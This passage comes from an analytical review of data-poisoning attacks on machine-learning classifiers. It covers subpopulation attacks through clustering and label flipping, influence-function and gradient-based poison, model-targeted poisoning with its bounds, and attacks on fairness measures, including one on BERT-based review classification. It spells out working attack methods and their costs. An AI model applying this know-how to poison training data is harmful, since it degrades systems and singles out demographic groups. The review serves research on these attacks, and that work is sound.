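3. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens these lists of numbers. It finds the directions in which the examples differ most and discards the rest. For CIFAR-10, ten numbers per image remained.
4. The k-means algorithm sorts the examples into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until little changes.
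5. The attacker picks a cluster. New inputs go through the same processing to determine whether they belong to it.

To find out which layer to use, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using clusters from different depths of the network. Over the five worst-hit groups, the average target damage was 18.7% with clusters of raw pixels, 29.0% with clusters from the first layer, and 32.7% with clusters from the last. This average fell slightly between the second layer (31.3%) and the third (30.5%), although they describe the rise as monotonic. The average over the ten worst-hit groups did rise at every step, from 15.7% to 29.7%. Most of the gain came from using a network layer instead of raw pixels, and the choice among the later layers mattered much less.

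The gain probably arises because the network bases its answer on the last layer's representation. If a group is compact there, the model can change its answer for that group without changing it for many other inputs. Images in a pixel cluster may have similar backgrounds but quite different representations, in which case no small change to the model would affect them all.

These averages somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because they cover the groups that turned out to be worst hit when Jagielski and colleagues measured damage on the test set. A real attacker has to pick a group before the victim trains anything. To choose one, the attacker could poison a surrogate model and measure the damage on spare auxiliary data, but the group worst hit in the surrogate may not be the worst hit in the victim's model.

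Clusters also have no names. On UTKFace, one cluster consisted mainly of older white men. Another contained mostly men with beards or darker skin, and possibly some white men photographed in poor light. Such clusters match demographic groups only roughly, but an attacker with a less specific goal can use clustering to find the subpopulations that are easiest to attack. Jagielski and colleagues imagine someone who wants to disrupt how self-driving cars detect street signs and doesn't much care which signs the cars misread.

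### Label flipping

In the basic method, the attacker draws αg members of the group from D_aux, gives them a wrong label t, and adds them to the data that the victim will collect. Here g is the number of group members in the clean training set, and α is the poisoning rate. Poisoning a group with 250 training images at α = 1 therefore requires 250 poison points, which is 1% of a training set of 25,000.

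Jagielski and colleagues give all the poison points the same label, choosing the one that maximizes the loss on the poison. This is the class that a clean model considers least likely. For a cluster of dogs, it might be "ship" and probably wouldn't be "cat". The attacker needs a surrogate model to find this label only if there are more than two classes. The least demanding form of the attack, FeatureMatch with label flipping on a two-class problem, therefore requires no knowledge of the victim's architecture or loss function and almost no computing power. The attacker needs only annotated examples and a way to insert them with the wrong label.

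The attacker doesn't know g, because the training set is secret. If D_aux comes from the same distribution as D, the group's share of D_aux is a good estimate of its share of D, but the attacker also has to know or guess the size of D to estimate g. If D_aux is no larger than D, it contains at most about g members of the group, so an attacker who wants α = 2 has to use some examples more than once.

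The wrong labels cause the target damage, but collateral damage depends on how well the filter function separates the group from other inputs. If it separates the group well, the model can learn the false label as an exception for that group. If it doesn't, correct labels on similar inputs outside the group may also keep the model from learning the false label.

### Adjusting the images as well

Label flipping leaves the inputs unchanged, but with images the attacker can also alter the pixels of each poison point so that it does more harm. Jagielski and colleagues tried two methods, both of which start from label-flipped images and improve them in many small steps. The resulting images don't have to look natural, but their pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. They didn't try this with text or tabular data. Pixel values can be adjusted gradually, unlike categorical fields such as marital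 status in a census record.

The first method uses influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had applied to targeted poisoning in 2017. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss on an input x_test whose true label is y_test, by changing the pixels x of a poison point with label y. The direction in which to change them is

∇ₓ I(x_test, y_test) = −∇_θ L(x_test, y_test, θ)ᵀ H_θ⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L(x, y, θ).

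Here L is the loss, and ∇_θ L lists how fast it changes with each parameter. The factors, read from right to left, trace the effect of the poison through training. The last factor describes how changing the pixels changes the poison point's pull on the parameters. The middle factor converts that change into a movement of the trained parameters. It assumes that the loss near the clean parameters θ is shaped like a bowl, whose curvature is given by the Hessian H_θ, a square table of second derivatives. The more sharply the bowl curves, the less the parameters move. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the loss on x_test. A subpopulation attacker doesn't have the test inputs, so they must use members of the group from D_aux instead.

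This method is slow because the Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. If the victim trains only the last layer of a large network, with about 8,000 parameters, the Hessian has about 64 million entries. If the victim trains all 134 million parameters of VGG-16, an image network that Jagielski and colleagues often use, it has about 18 quadrillion. Practical versions use approximations that avoid writing out the full Hessian, but the calculations involving it still take most of the running time.

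The second method, which Jagielski and colleagues call gradient optimization, does without the Hessian. It treats the whole effect of the poison as a single step of gradient descent from the clean parameters θ_old. With n clean points and m poison points, this step is

θ_new = θ_old − (η / (n + m)) · [ Σ ∇_θ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ_old) + Σ ∇_θ L(xⱼᵖ, yⱼᵖ, θ_old) ],

where the first sum runs over the clean points and the second over the poison points. The attacker can't affect the first sum, so only the second matters. Let X_a and Y_a be members of the group from D_aux and their labels, and let X_p and Y_p be the poison. The attacker then looks for the poison that maximizes

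∇_θ L(X_a, Y_a, θ_old) · ∇_θ L(X_p, Y_p, θ_old).

This product is large when training on the poison moves the parameters in the same direction as training on X_a with the labels Y_a would. That harms the group only if Y_a contains the attacker's false labels. Jagielski and colleagues describe the aim as increasing the loss on the target data, which would fit the true labels, but with true labels the attacker would want the product to be as small as possible, so the signs in their derivation only work for false labels. Each poison image is therefore meant to have as nearly as possible the same effect on training as a large number of mislabelled group members. The update is the same as that of the influence method with H_θ replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the loss as curving equally in all directions.

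The table gives the average target damage on UTKFace over the same ten groups. In the small model, the victim trains only the last layer of VGG-16 and keeps the other layers fixed after pretraining on a large image collection. In the large model, the victim retrains every layer.

| Model | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Label flipping | 3.2% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Small | Gradient optimization | 4.9% | 15.5% | 20.6% |
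| Small | Influence functions | 23.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Large | Label flipping | 13.4% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
| Large | Gradient optimization | 13.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Large | Influence functions | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

On the small model at α = 1, gradient optimization nearly doubled the damage from label flipping, and influence functions more than doubled it again. At α = 0.5, influence functions did nearly twice as much damage as label flipping did with four times as many poison points.

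Influence functions took 5.4 hours per attack on average for 250 steps, while gradient optimization took about 40 seconds for 50 steps, so each influence-function step took about 100 times as long. Koh and Liang had used 2,000 steps. Still, 5.4 hours isn't much for an attacker who only has to make the poison once, and it may well be harder to insert poisoned points than to buy computing time.

None of this carried over to the large model, where gradient optimization made little difference at α = 0.5 and weakened the attack at α = 1 and α = 2. The influence method didn't finish its first step in the five minutes Jagielski and colleagues allowed, and they estimated that a full attack at that speed would have taken more than a day. Because gradient optimization approximates influence functions, they connect its failure to other researchers' finding that influence functions break down on deep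 networks.

Another possible reason is that the attacker has to calculate the gradients on a surrogate, because the victim's parameters are secret. If the victim trains only the last layer, the surrogate and the victim's model share all the other layers, so poison that suits one should suit the other. But if the victim retrains all 134 million parameters, the two models can differ in every layer. Whatever the reason, the attacker's extra knowledge didn't help on the large model, where plain label flipping was the best method that Jagielski and colleagues could run.

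### What happens when the architecture is unknown

To test an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, Jagielski and colleagues formed clusters from the internal representations of a ResNet-50 and used them to attack a VGG-16 with all layers retrained on CIFAR-10. At α = 1, the average damage over the five worst-hit groups was 15.7%, compared with 61.6% when the clusters came from the victim's own architecture. Most groups lost 15 to 16 points in the mismatched case, and collateral damage stayed at or below 2%.

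Jagielski and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps but isn't necessary. This is true if any noticeable damage counts as success, but without that knowledge the attacker lost about three quarters of the effect. Presumably a cluster that is compact in ResNet-50's representation is spread out in VGG-16's and mixed with other images, whose correct labels counteract the poison. That would fit the layer experiment, in which the attack worked better the closer the clusters were to what the victim's model used for its decision.

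Strangely, the damage in the mismatched case hardly depended on the amount of poison. It was 15.9% at α = 0.5 and 16.1% at α = 2, while in the matched case the same increase in poison more than doubled the damage, from 29.4% to 62.7%. The mismatched damage also barely varied between groups, with 16.1% for the worst-hit group at α = 1 and an average of 15.5% over the worst ten. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain either result. If the pattern is real, an attacker with poor clusters can't make up for them by adding more poison.

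The experiment also doesn't restrict the attacker's knowledge very much. The attacker still had 25,000 auxiliary images from the same distribution as the victim's data. An attacker may also be able to guess the architecture, because many developers start from one of a few well-known pretrained networks, as Jagielski and colleagues did. Testing the attack with auxiliary data that match the victim's less closely would be more informative, since every version of the attack depends on auxiliary data.

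### Attackers with more knowledge or more access

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) assume a different attacker, who knows the exact training data, the kind of model and every detail of the training process. This attacker picks a target model, a set of parameters that misclassifies the whole group, then adds points that bring the victim's model closer to it. The attacker can still only add points, because changing or removing existing ones would typically take administrative access. But the added points can have any features and any label, so they needn't resemble real data.

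Suya and colleagues concede that assuming a fully informed attacker may be unrealistic in many cases, but they want to find out how much damage is possible. An attacker who knows less, or who can only insert realistic examples with flipped labels, can't do better than the best possible attack by someone without these limits. The damage done by the fully informed attacker is therefore a useful upper bound for all the others, provided that the researchers' method comes close to the best possible attack.

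They also borrowed ClusterMatch to define their groups, dividing the Adult data into 20 clusters and keeping only the low earners in each. They then attacked the three clusters on which the clean model was most accurate. It made no mistakes on these, so every error after poisoning is due to the poison.

Gupta and colleagues give the attacker less knowledge but more access. Their attacker doesn't see the model's weights or the validation data, but can relabel existing members of the group in the training set. All their tasks have two classes, so relabelling means replacing y with 1 − y. They define groups by combinations of yes-or-no annotations, so m annotations give 2ᵐ groups that don't overlap. The attacker only has to edit labels and tell which examples belong to the group, and needs no auxiliary data, surrogate model or clustering. An insider, or a contractor who labels the data, might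 be able to do this.

Both attacks are called label flipping. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, defines label flipping as altering training labels while leaving the data unchanged. Gupta and colleagues do this, but Jagielski and colleagues only add examples, so their method isn't label flipping by the survey's definition.

An attacker who has compromised the training software may not need to tamper with the dataset. *(A)iSpy* shows that such software can mislabel a chosen subpopulation during training.

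### One symbol, two amounts of poison

The difference between adding and relabelling also affects what α means. Jagielski and colleagues add αg poison points to a group with g clean ones. Gupta and colleagues can't do that, since at α = 2 they would have to relabel twice as many examples as the group contains. They relabel

α · g / (1 + α)

of the existing points instead. This leaves g / (1 + α) correct ones, so there are again α poison points for every clean one. The table shows the result for a group with 300 members in the training set.

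| α | Added: poison points | Added: clean points | Relabelled: poison points | Relabelled: clean points left | Share of wrong labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |

Both definitions give the same share of wrong labels in the group, but with different amounts of poison. At α = 2, an attacker who adds points needs three times as many as one who relabels existing ones.

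The resulting training sets also differ. If the clean training set has 25,000 points, the group is initially 1.2% of it. Adding 600 poison points raises this to about 3.5%, so the group has roughly three times as much weight in the training loss. Relabelling leaves the group at 1.2% but makes 200 of its 300 correct labels wrong. It isn't obvious which does more damage, and the answer may depend on the model. A damage figure at α = 2 from Gupta and colleagues therefore can't be compared directly with one at α = 2 from Jagielski and colleagues, even for the same group and architecture.

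## How much damage does it do, and at what cost compared with the two extremes?

Jagielski and colleagues attacked groups of CIFAR-10 images by adding one poison point for every clean member of a group. In the five groups out of 100 where the attack worked best, error rates rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points. Each attack used about 181 poison points, or 0.7% of the training set. The increases in error were much smaller on some other datasets.

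### Four datasets, small and large models

For each dataset, Jagielski and colleagues kept a test set that shared no examples with the victim's training data or the attacker's auxiliary data. They measured target damage only on test examples from the attacked group, none of which the attacker had seen.

The experiments used four datasets, CIFAR-10, UTKFace, UCI Adult and IMDB, the last of which is a collection of 50,000 film reviews that the model has to classify as positive or negative. They attacked both a small and a large model on each image and review dataset. The large model was a pretrained network, VGG-16 for images and the language model BERT for reviews, with every layer retrained. The small model was the same network with only the last part retrained, except on CIFAR-10, where it was the convolutional network from the layer experiment. UCI Adult, the census dataset, had only one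 model, a network with ten hidden units.

The table shows the damage label flipping did to groups found by ClusterMatch, with 100 clusters per dataset. Each figure is the average damage, in percentage points, over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Poison points at α = 1 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 121 |
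| CIFAR-10 | Large | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 181 |
| UTKFace | Small | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 48 |
| UTKFace | Large | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 38 |
| IMDB | Small | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 171 |
| IMDB | Large | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 136 |
| UCI Adult | Single model | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 45 |

The last column is approximate because Jagielski and colleagues averaged group sizes over the three poisoning rates, and the worst-hit groups can differ between rates. For example, the averaged size for the single worst-hit CIFAR-10 group on the large model is 144, but their headline attack, which did about 74 points of damage, used 126 poison points.

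Adding more poison sometimes increased the damage a lot and sometimes barely at all. On the large CIFAR-10 model, going from α = 0.5 to α = 1 doubled the damage, but going from 1 to 2 added only about one percentage point. Film reviews were the hardest to attack. The experiments covered only a sample of the review clusters because BERT takes so long to train, so some more vulnerable clusters may have been missed.

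The attack mostly did less damage to demographic groups chosen with FeatureMatch than to clusters. On the small face model, the five worst-hit combinations of age and race lost 9.4, 14.0 and 19.2 percentage points at the three rates, and on the census data the five worst-hit groups lost 14.3, 21.0 and 19.5. On faces, ClusterMatch was clearly ahead only at α = 2, although Jagielski and colleagues conclude that it is nearly always more effective. The comparison also favours clusters, since the five worst of 100 clusters will tend to look worse than the five worst of 20 demographic groups even if the attack works equally well on both.

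*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a more recent experiment, needed far less poison. The attacker relabelled trucks as cars in the training data of a classifier that recognizes vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so the attacker relabelled roughly one truck in six, which corresponds to α = 0.2. The 95.7% figure isn't quite the same as target damage, though. If the clean model had recognized nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 96% of them would have lowered overall accuracy by almost three percentage points, yet accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks as something other than cars, or the retrained model did better on other vehicles.

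### Reading "worst 1, 5 and 10"

Jagielski and colleagues report average damage over the worst one, five and ten groups, ranked by damage on the test set, so a typical group suffers less. At α = 0.5 on the small face model, the ten worst-hit demographic groups lost an average of 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the five worst lost 9.4. The groups ranked sixth to tenth must have lost about 1.4 on average, and the remaining ten of the 20 groups can't have lost more than that. So at this rate the attack barely affected at least half of the demographic groups. Even at α = 2, no group in any of the experiments fell to 0% accuracy.

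Some of the test groups also seem to have been tiny. On the small model, the worst-hit UTKFace cluster lost 22.2, 22.2 and 55.6 percentage points at the three rates. These are two ninths, two ninths and five ninths, which would fit a cluster of nine test faces. The worst-hit demographic group lost exactly 40.0 points at every rate, which could be two faces out of five.

Picking the worst of many small groups exaggerates the damage. If an attack makes the model misclassify a random 10% of the inputs in every group, and each of 100 groups has nine test members, then at least one group will more likely than not have four or more members misclassified, which is damage of 44% or higher. The single-group results for faces and census data are therefore weak evidence. The CIFAR-10 results are much stronger evidence because groups of the size attacked there have around 70 test images each, so chance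 can't explain much of the average damage of 61.6.

Noise may also be why damage doesn't always rise with α. In the worst-hit demographic group in the census data, damage rose from 31.1 percentage points to 46.7 and then fell to 25.0. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the oddities of optimizing a nonconvex loss, which can have many separate low points. They add that damage always rose with α when the loss was convex, but in their influence-function attack on the small face model, it fell from 38.6 at α = 1 to 35.2 at α = 2. The loss there is convex because only the last layer is trained.

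### The price of a known target

Targeted attacks need many poison points per mistake, but they often succeed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. Gradient matching alters the poison images slightly so that training on them pushes the model towards the wrong answer for the target. The attacker tried to make the model misclassify each aeroplane as each of the nine other classes, and could alter 1% of the training set, or 500 images. Each attempt was tested on eight newly trained models, and the average success rate was 78.9%. In 59% of cases the attack worked on all eight models, while in 17% it worked on fewer than 40% of them.

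The choice of target mattered more when there was less poison. The same study attacked photographs of dogs with only 50 altered images. The success rate was 66% for photographs that clean models had often misclassified during training, and 26% for those they had almost always classified correctly.

In the Witches' Brew experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the attack succeeded on average on 7.2% of random targets and 13.4% of clustered ones, or only about two and four images out of 30. They describe the attack as 86% more effective on clusters, but the improvement was very uneven across the 24 attacks of each kind. The best attack on a cluster succeeded on 95.1% of its targets, compared with 30.0% for the best attack on a random set. The ten best attacks averaged 26.4% on clusters and 11.4% on random sets, so the other 14 of each kind averaged about 4%. Choosing targets from a cluster seems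 to have helped a great deal with a few clusters but not with most.

In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter a single training image so that a model would misclassify as many as possible of 30 photographs of one dog. The model misclassified 53% of them. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the experiment with other dog pictures, using ten random sets of 30 and ten sets of 30 that each came from one cluster, again with one poison image per set.

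| Targets | Best set | Average of best five sets | Steps until all 30 were misclassified, in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 photographs of one dog (Koh and Liang) | 53% | Not applicable | 2,000 steps run, without complete success |
| 30 random dogs | 100% | 24% | 380 |
| 30 dogs from one cluster | 100% | 60% | 250 |

Random selection and clustering each produced at least one set on which the attack succeeded completely. On the next four sets, success averaged 5% for random dogs and 50% for clusters. The clustered attacks also took about 30 minutes instead of 45. The comparison with Koh and Liang is less informative because Jagielski and colleagues found their own pictures easier to attack in general. This was probably because the pictures came from a different collection.

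The influence-function attack caused 30 mistakes with only one poison image, but it required detailed knowledge of the victim's model and access to the 30 images. Witches' Brew makes more realistic assumptions, and its 500 poison points caused about four mistakes. Label flipping used 181 poison points to cause errors on most of a group, including members the attacker had never seen. The poison in Witches' Brew keeps its correct labels and looks almost unchanged, whereas label flipping gives images false labels, so these results don't show that groups inherently take less poison to attack than single images. An attacker who can use false labels might need only a handful of mislabelled near-copies to change the answer for one image.

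### The price of harming everyone

Availability attacks on neural networks were fairly weak for a long time. A 2022 method that added poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.5 percentage points. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated whether better methods could do more damage or whether there is a limit to what poison can achieve.

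They start from a target model w with poor accuracy, which they make by directly corrupting the parameters of a clean one. Training will tend to stay at w if the loss there has no downhill direction, meaning that the gradients of the clean data and the poison cancel:

g(clean; w) + ε · g(poison; w) = 0

Here g is the average gradient of the loss and ε is the ratio of poison points to clean points. The Gradient Canceling attack adjusts the poison points to bring this sum as close to zero as possible.

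For classifiers there is a minimum ε. In logistic regression, however extreme a poison point is, the product w · g(poison; w) can't be lower than about −0.28. If the clean data pull against the target model, so that w · g(clean; w) is positive, the attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ w · g(clean; w) / 0.28.

For neural networks, a similar formula gives a necessary condition for reproducing a target model. The threshold for the CIFAR-10 target model was 1.29, or 129 poison points for every 100 clean ones, but an attacker can do much of the damage with less poison. The target model was 21.7 percentage points less accurate than the clean one. Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy by 13.7 points with 3% poison, 16.4 with 10% and 18.3 with 100%.

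The formula also suggests why attacking a group might take fewer poisoned points. If a target model errs only on a small group, only that group's clean points should have large gradients, so the average clean gradient should be small. Lu and colleagues don't test this.

The next table puts the three kinds of attack side by side. All the results are for CIFAR-10.

| Goal | Method | Poison as a share of training data | Result |
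|---|---|---|---|
| One known image | Gradient matching | 1% | Success in 79% of attempts |
| 30 known images from one cluster | Witches' Brew | 1% | Errors on 13.4% of them |
| One group, including unseen members | Label flipping, large model | 0.7% | 61.6 points of damage to the group (average of worst five) |
| Everyone | Gradient Canceling | 3% | 13.7-point fall in overall accuracy |
| Everyone | Gradient Canceling | 100% | 18.3-point fall in overall accuracy |

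It would be easy to conclude that attacking a group is the best bargain, but that depends on what one counts. Since a group's share of the training data is about the same as its share of future inputs, a group attack raises overall error, apart from collateral damage, by

(share of poison) × (target damage) / α.

The CIFAR-10 group attack at α = 1 therefore raises overall error by about 0.6 percentage points for each 1% of poison. Gradient Canceling with 3% poison raises it by 4.6 points for each 1%, about seven times as much. The group attack's advantage is that it concentrates errors on the group the attacker chose. Members of that group are much worse off under the group attack, which makes the model err on an extra 62% of them, than under Gradient Canceling, which makes it err on an extra 14% of everybody.

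Even this comparison is rough. The group results come from a VGG-16 with 86.3% clean accuracy and 25,000 training images, while Lu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 95.0% clean accuracy and 35,000 training images. Their attacker knows the victim's training data, and the poison need not be a valid image. In a test on handwritten digits, 3% poison did 9.6 percentage points of damage, but only 5.9 when they clipped it to the range of the clean data. But their poison keeps the original labels of the images it starts from, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling.

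Suya and colleagues used the same method to attack groups and to lower overall accuracy, mainly on linear models, though they used different datasets for the two goals. Their three group attacks on a support vector machine each used between 1,866 and 2,163 poison points, or 12% to 14% of the clean census data, and reduced accuracy in the groups from 100% to at most 0.5%. They needed 5,458 poison points, or 42% of the clean data, to cut overall accuracy from 98.9% to 90.2% on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. But on a task of telling dogs from fish, 32 poison points, or 1.8%, cut it from 98.5% to 89.8%. The differences between datasets are at least as large as any difference between goals.

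Much of the poison can go toward causing the last few mistakes. In one of the three groups, the first fifth of the poison, about 430 points, reduced accuracy from 100% to 24.3%. Suya and colleagues also calculate that no attack could produce nearly the same model as theirs with much less poison. For one of the groups, the minimum was 1,667 poison points, and they used 1,866. But that minimum applies to one particular model, and a different model that fails on the same group might take less poison to produce.

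More recent work on availability attacks also finds large differences between datasets. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), the largest fall in accuracy was 29 percentage points, on a dataset of banknotes. On a stock-market dataset, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, but the clean model was only 51% accurate.

### Damage to people

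When the attacked group is demographic, target damage is also a form of unfairness. In the census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. On UTKFace, the easiest group to attack was people aged 60 or over in the category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2 percentage points. The 40-point fall may rest on only five test faces, so it doesn't establish that older Latino and Middle Eastern people are generally easier to attack.

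Jagielski and colleagues present these cases as a proof of concept, and the attacker still only tries to raise one group's error rate. Other researchers have pursued a different goal, attacking fairness measures, which compare two groups. Suppose a lender's model correctly approves 50 qualified applicants from a group and correctly rejects 50 unqualified ones. If poison makes it reject 20 of the qualified applicants and approve 20 of the unqualified ones, its accuracy for the group falls from 100% to 60%, but it still approves half of the group's applicants, so a measure that compares approval rates between groups doesn't change. An attacker can also widen the gap in approval rates without lowering the model's accuracy on the disadvantaged group, by making it approve unqualified members of the other group.

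Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, attack the ratio of these rates, known as disparate impact:

D = P(favourable prediction | unprivileged) / P(favourable prediction | privileged).

US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The attacker takes a validation set, labels every unprivileged person "favourable" and every privileged person "unfavourable", and looks for poison that maximizes the model's loss on these labels. The model then tends to predict the opposite: unfavourable for unprivileged people and favourable for privileged people.

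Solans and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida, used here to predict whether someone will be rearrested within two years. The attack made the predictions less fair with a more modest effect on accuracy, while an ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. On artificial data, most of the unfairness came from favourable predictions for privileged people who didn't merit them. In the same data, unprivileged people who merited a favourable prediction became slightly more likely to get one, whereas a subpopulation attack on the unprivileged group would have aimed to make them less likely to get one.

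The attack in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) aims instead to lower overall accuracy. It targets models trained under a fairness constraint that requires similar error rates for Black and white people with the same true label. The attacker puts most of the poison in the smallest subgroup, which in COMPAS is Black people with the rarer label. Because the model can't fit the poisoned subgroup well, it satisfies the constraint by becoming less accurate for the white majority.

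The fairness constraint applies only to the training data, which now contain poison, so it no longer ensures fairness on clean test data. With 10% poison, the largest gap in error rates between the two groups on test data grew from 0.06 to 0.37, although the constraint allowed a gap of only 0.01 in training. An attack on an unconstrained model widened its gap only from 0.21 to 0.26. The attacker could widen the gap without false labels, by choosing which real examples to add. However, Chang and colleagues first took the examples that were hardest for a model to classify out of the clean data and let the attacker use them, which probably helped the attack.

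Chan and Tong (2025) make the most direct attempt to create a gap, in *Adversarial Bias*. They measure the gap in the rate of favourable predictions between two groups, and also the largest such gap among people with the same true label. Both reach their maximum of 1 if the model gives a favourable prediction to everyone in one group and nobody in the other. To push a model towards this rule, the attacker finds people whose predictions break it, copies their records, and labels the copies according to their group. Chan and Tong prove that enough poison of a suitable kind will make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, follow the rule completely.

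Chan and Tong describe the poison as a small fraction of the data, but the results in their main table are for as many poison points as clean ones. For logistic regression on COMPAS, with gender as the group, both gaps rose by 0.77 and accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. An attacker who wants the largest possible gap can't avoid some loss of accuracy. Going by the group sizes and labels they report, a model that used only gender would be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS, and about 59% and 62% of the time on their other two datasets.

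## Why are some groups easier to poison than others?

Jagielski and colleagues found that the same attack, with the same amount of poison per group member, could ruin a model's accuracy on one group and barely affect its accuracy on another. They didn't investigate why. Rose and colleagues compare groups by attack difficulty, the smallest number of poison points found to reach the attacker's goal, divided by the size of the clean training set. In their experiments, the goal is to make the model misclassify half of the group. If that takes 200 poison points and the clean training set has 10,000 examples, the difficulty is 0.02.

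This number measures how hard the group is to poison only if the attack is close to the best possible one. Otherwise, one group may require more poison than another just because the attack works poorly on it. Rose and colleagues therefore used model-targeted poisoning, a method from Suya and colleagues with mathematical guarantees for some kinds of model.

### Choosing the poisoned model first

Most poisoning attacks search directly for poison that causes the errors the attacker wants. They usually improve the poison in small steps, so they can get stuck when no small change helps, even if much better poison exists. In the attack by Suya and colleagues, the attacker first picks a target model, θ_p, and then looks for poison that leads to it.

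To find a target model, the attacker adds mislabelled examples to a copy of the training data and trains a model on it. Varying the number of examples, and how often each is repeated, produces a range of candidates. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest loss on the clean data among those that misclassify the group. This step can use any amount of poison, because only the resulting parameters matter.

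The attacker then builds the real poison one point at a time:

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison so far. In the first round there is no poison, so θ_t is the clean model.
2. Among all valid inputs x and labels y, find the point that maximizes l(θ_t; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y), where l is the loss on a single point.
3. Add that point to the poison and go back to step 1.

Step 2 finds the point on which the current model does worst compared with the target model. Adding this point to the training data raises the current model's training loss by more than the target model's, so retraining tends to move the model towards the target. The attacker can stop when the largest remaining difference in loss between the two models is small enough, when the model makes enough mistakes on the group, or when the poison budget runs out.

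Suya and colleagues mainly attacked support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that use the hinge loss

l = max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b)),

where y is +1 or −1, and w and b are the parameters. The loss is zero for points well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side. Step 2 has an exact solution for SVMs. For logistic regression the attacker can only approximate it, but the attack still worked well. On one group in the census data, 1,630 poison points reduced a logistic regression model's accuracy to 0.5%. An earlier model-targeted method, the KKT attack, left accuracy at 95.8% with the same target model and the same number of points.

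### What a target model costs

The first theorem says how close the attack gets to its target. Let L(θ; D) be the total loss of model θ on the clean data D, and let θ_c be the clean model. With T poison points, the attack reaches a model whose loss on any possible point exceeds the target model's by at most

ε = [regret(T) + L(θ_p; D) − L(θ_c; D)] / (γT).

Here γ is a positive constant that depends on the target model and the task. Regret comes from online learning, where a learner updates its model after each loss in a sequence. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model for the whole sequence. If the loss is convex and training includes a suitable penalty on large parameters, regret grows no faster than log T. Dividing by T then makes ε shrink towards zero as the attacker adds poison.

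The loss gap, L(θ_p; D) − L(θ_c; D), measures how much worse the target model fits the clean data than the clean model does. The poison has to overcome this difference. Each new point favours the target over the current model by some amount. The proof shows that the sum of these amounts over all T rounds is at most the loss gap plus the regret, up to constants, so their average falls as T grows. The guarantee applies to the best of the T intermediate models, which may not be the last one. The proof also includes a term for the penalty on large parameters, which the theorem as stated omits.

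The second theorem gives a minimum number of poison points. Suppose m poison points make training produce exactly θ_p. Then no other model θ can have a lower total loss on the clean data and the poison together. The poison must therefore favour θ_p over θ by at least as much as the clean data favour θ over θ_p. A single point can favour θ_p by no more than the largest possible value of l(θ; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y). Leaving out the penalty terms again, this gives

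m ≥ [L(θ_p; D) − L(θ; D)] / max over (x, y) of [l(θ; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y)].

This lower bound holds for every θ, so the attacker or defender can try many models and keep the highest bound. For example, suppose the total loss on the clean data is 600 lower for θ than for θ_p, and no single point's loss can be more than 3 lower for θ_p than for θ. The attack then needs at least 200 poisoning points. When θ is the clean model, the numerator is the loss gap.

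Both theorems suggest that an attacker needs few poison points to reach a target model that fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model does. Suya and colleagues tested this on classifying handwritten 1s and 7s. They made two target models that each misclassified about 11% of test digits, one with a total clean loss of 4,941 and the other with 3,233. Getting equally close to each target took 5,810 poison points for the first and 2,432 for the second.

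For one group in the census data, which had 15,682 training points, the second theorem gives the minimum of about 1,667 poison points mentioned earlier. The attack used 1,866. A fifth of them lowered accuracy on the group only from 100% to 98.4%, but two fifths lowered it to 51.6%, four fifths to 2.7%, and all of them to 0.5%.

An attacker can use fewer poison points by aiming for a different model. In a separate experiment, Suya and colleagues picked target models with a higher loss on the group but still a relatively low loss on the clean data as a whole. They then needed only 1,179 to 1,268 poison points to reduce SVM accuracy to 0% on three groups, selected in the same way as in the main experiment. If these are the same three groups, which seems likely, choosing a better target model was enough to bring the number of points below the minimum of 1,667.

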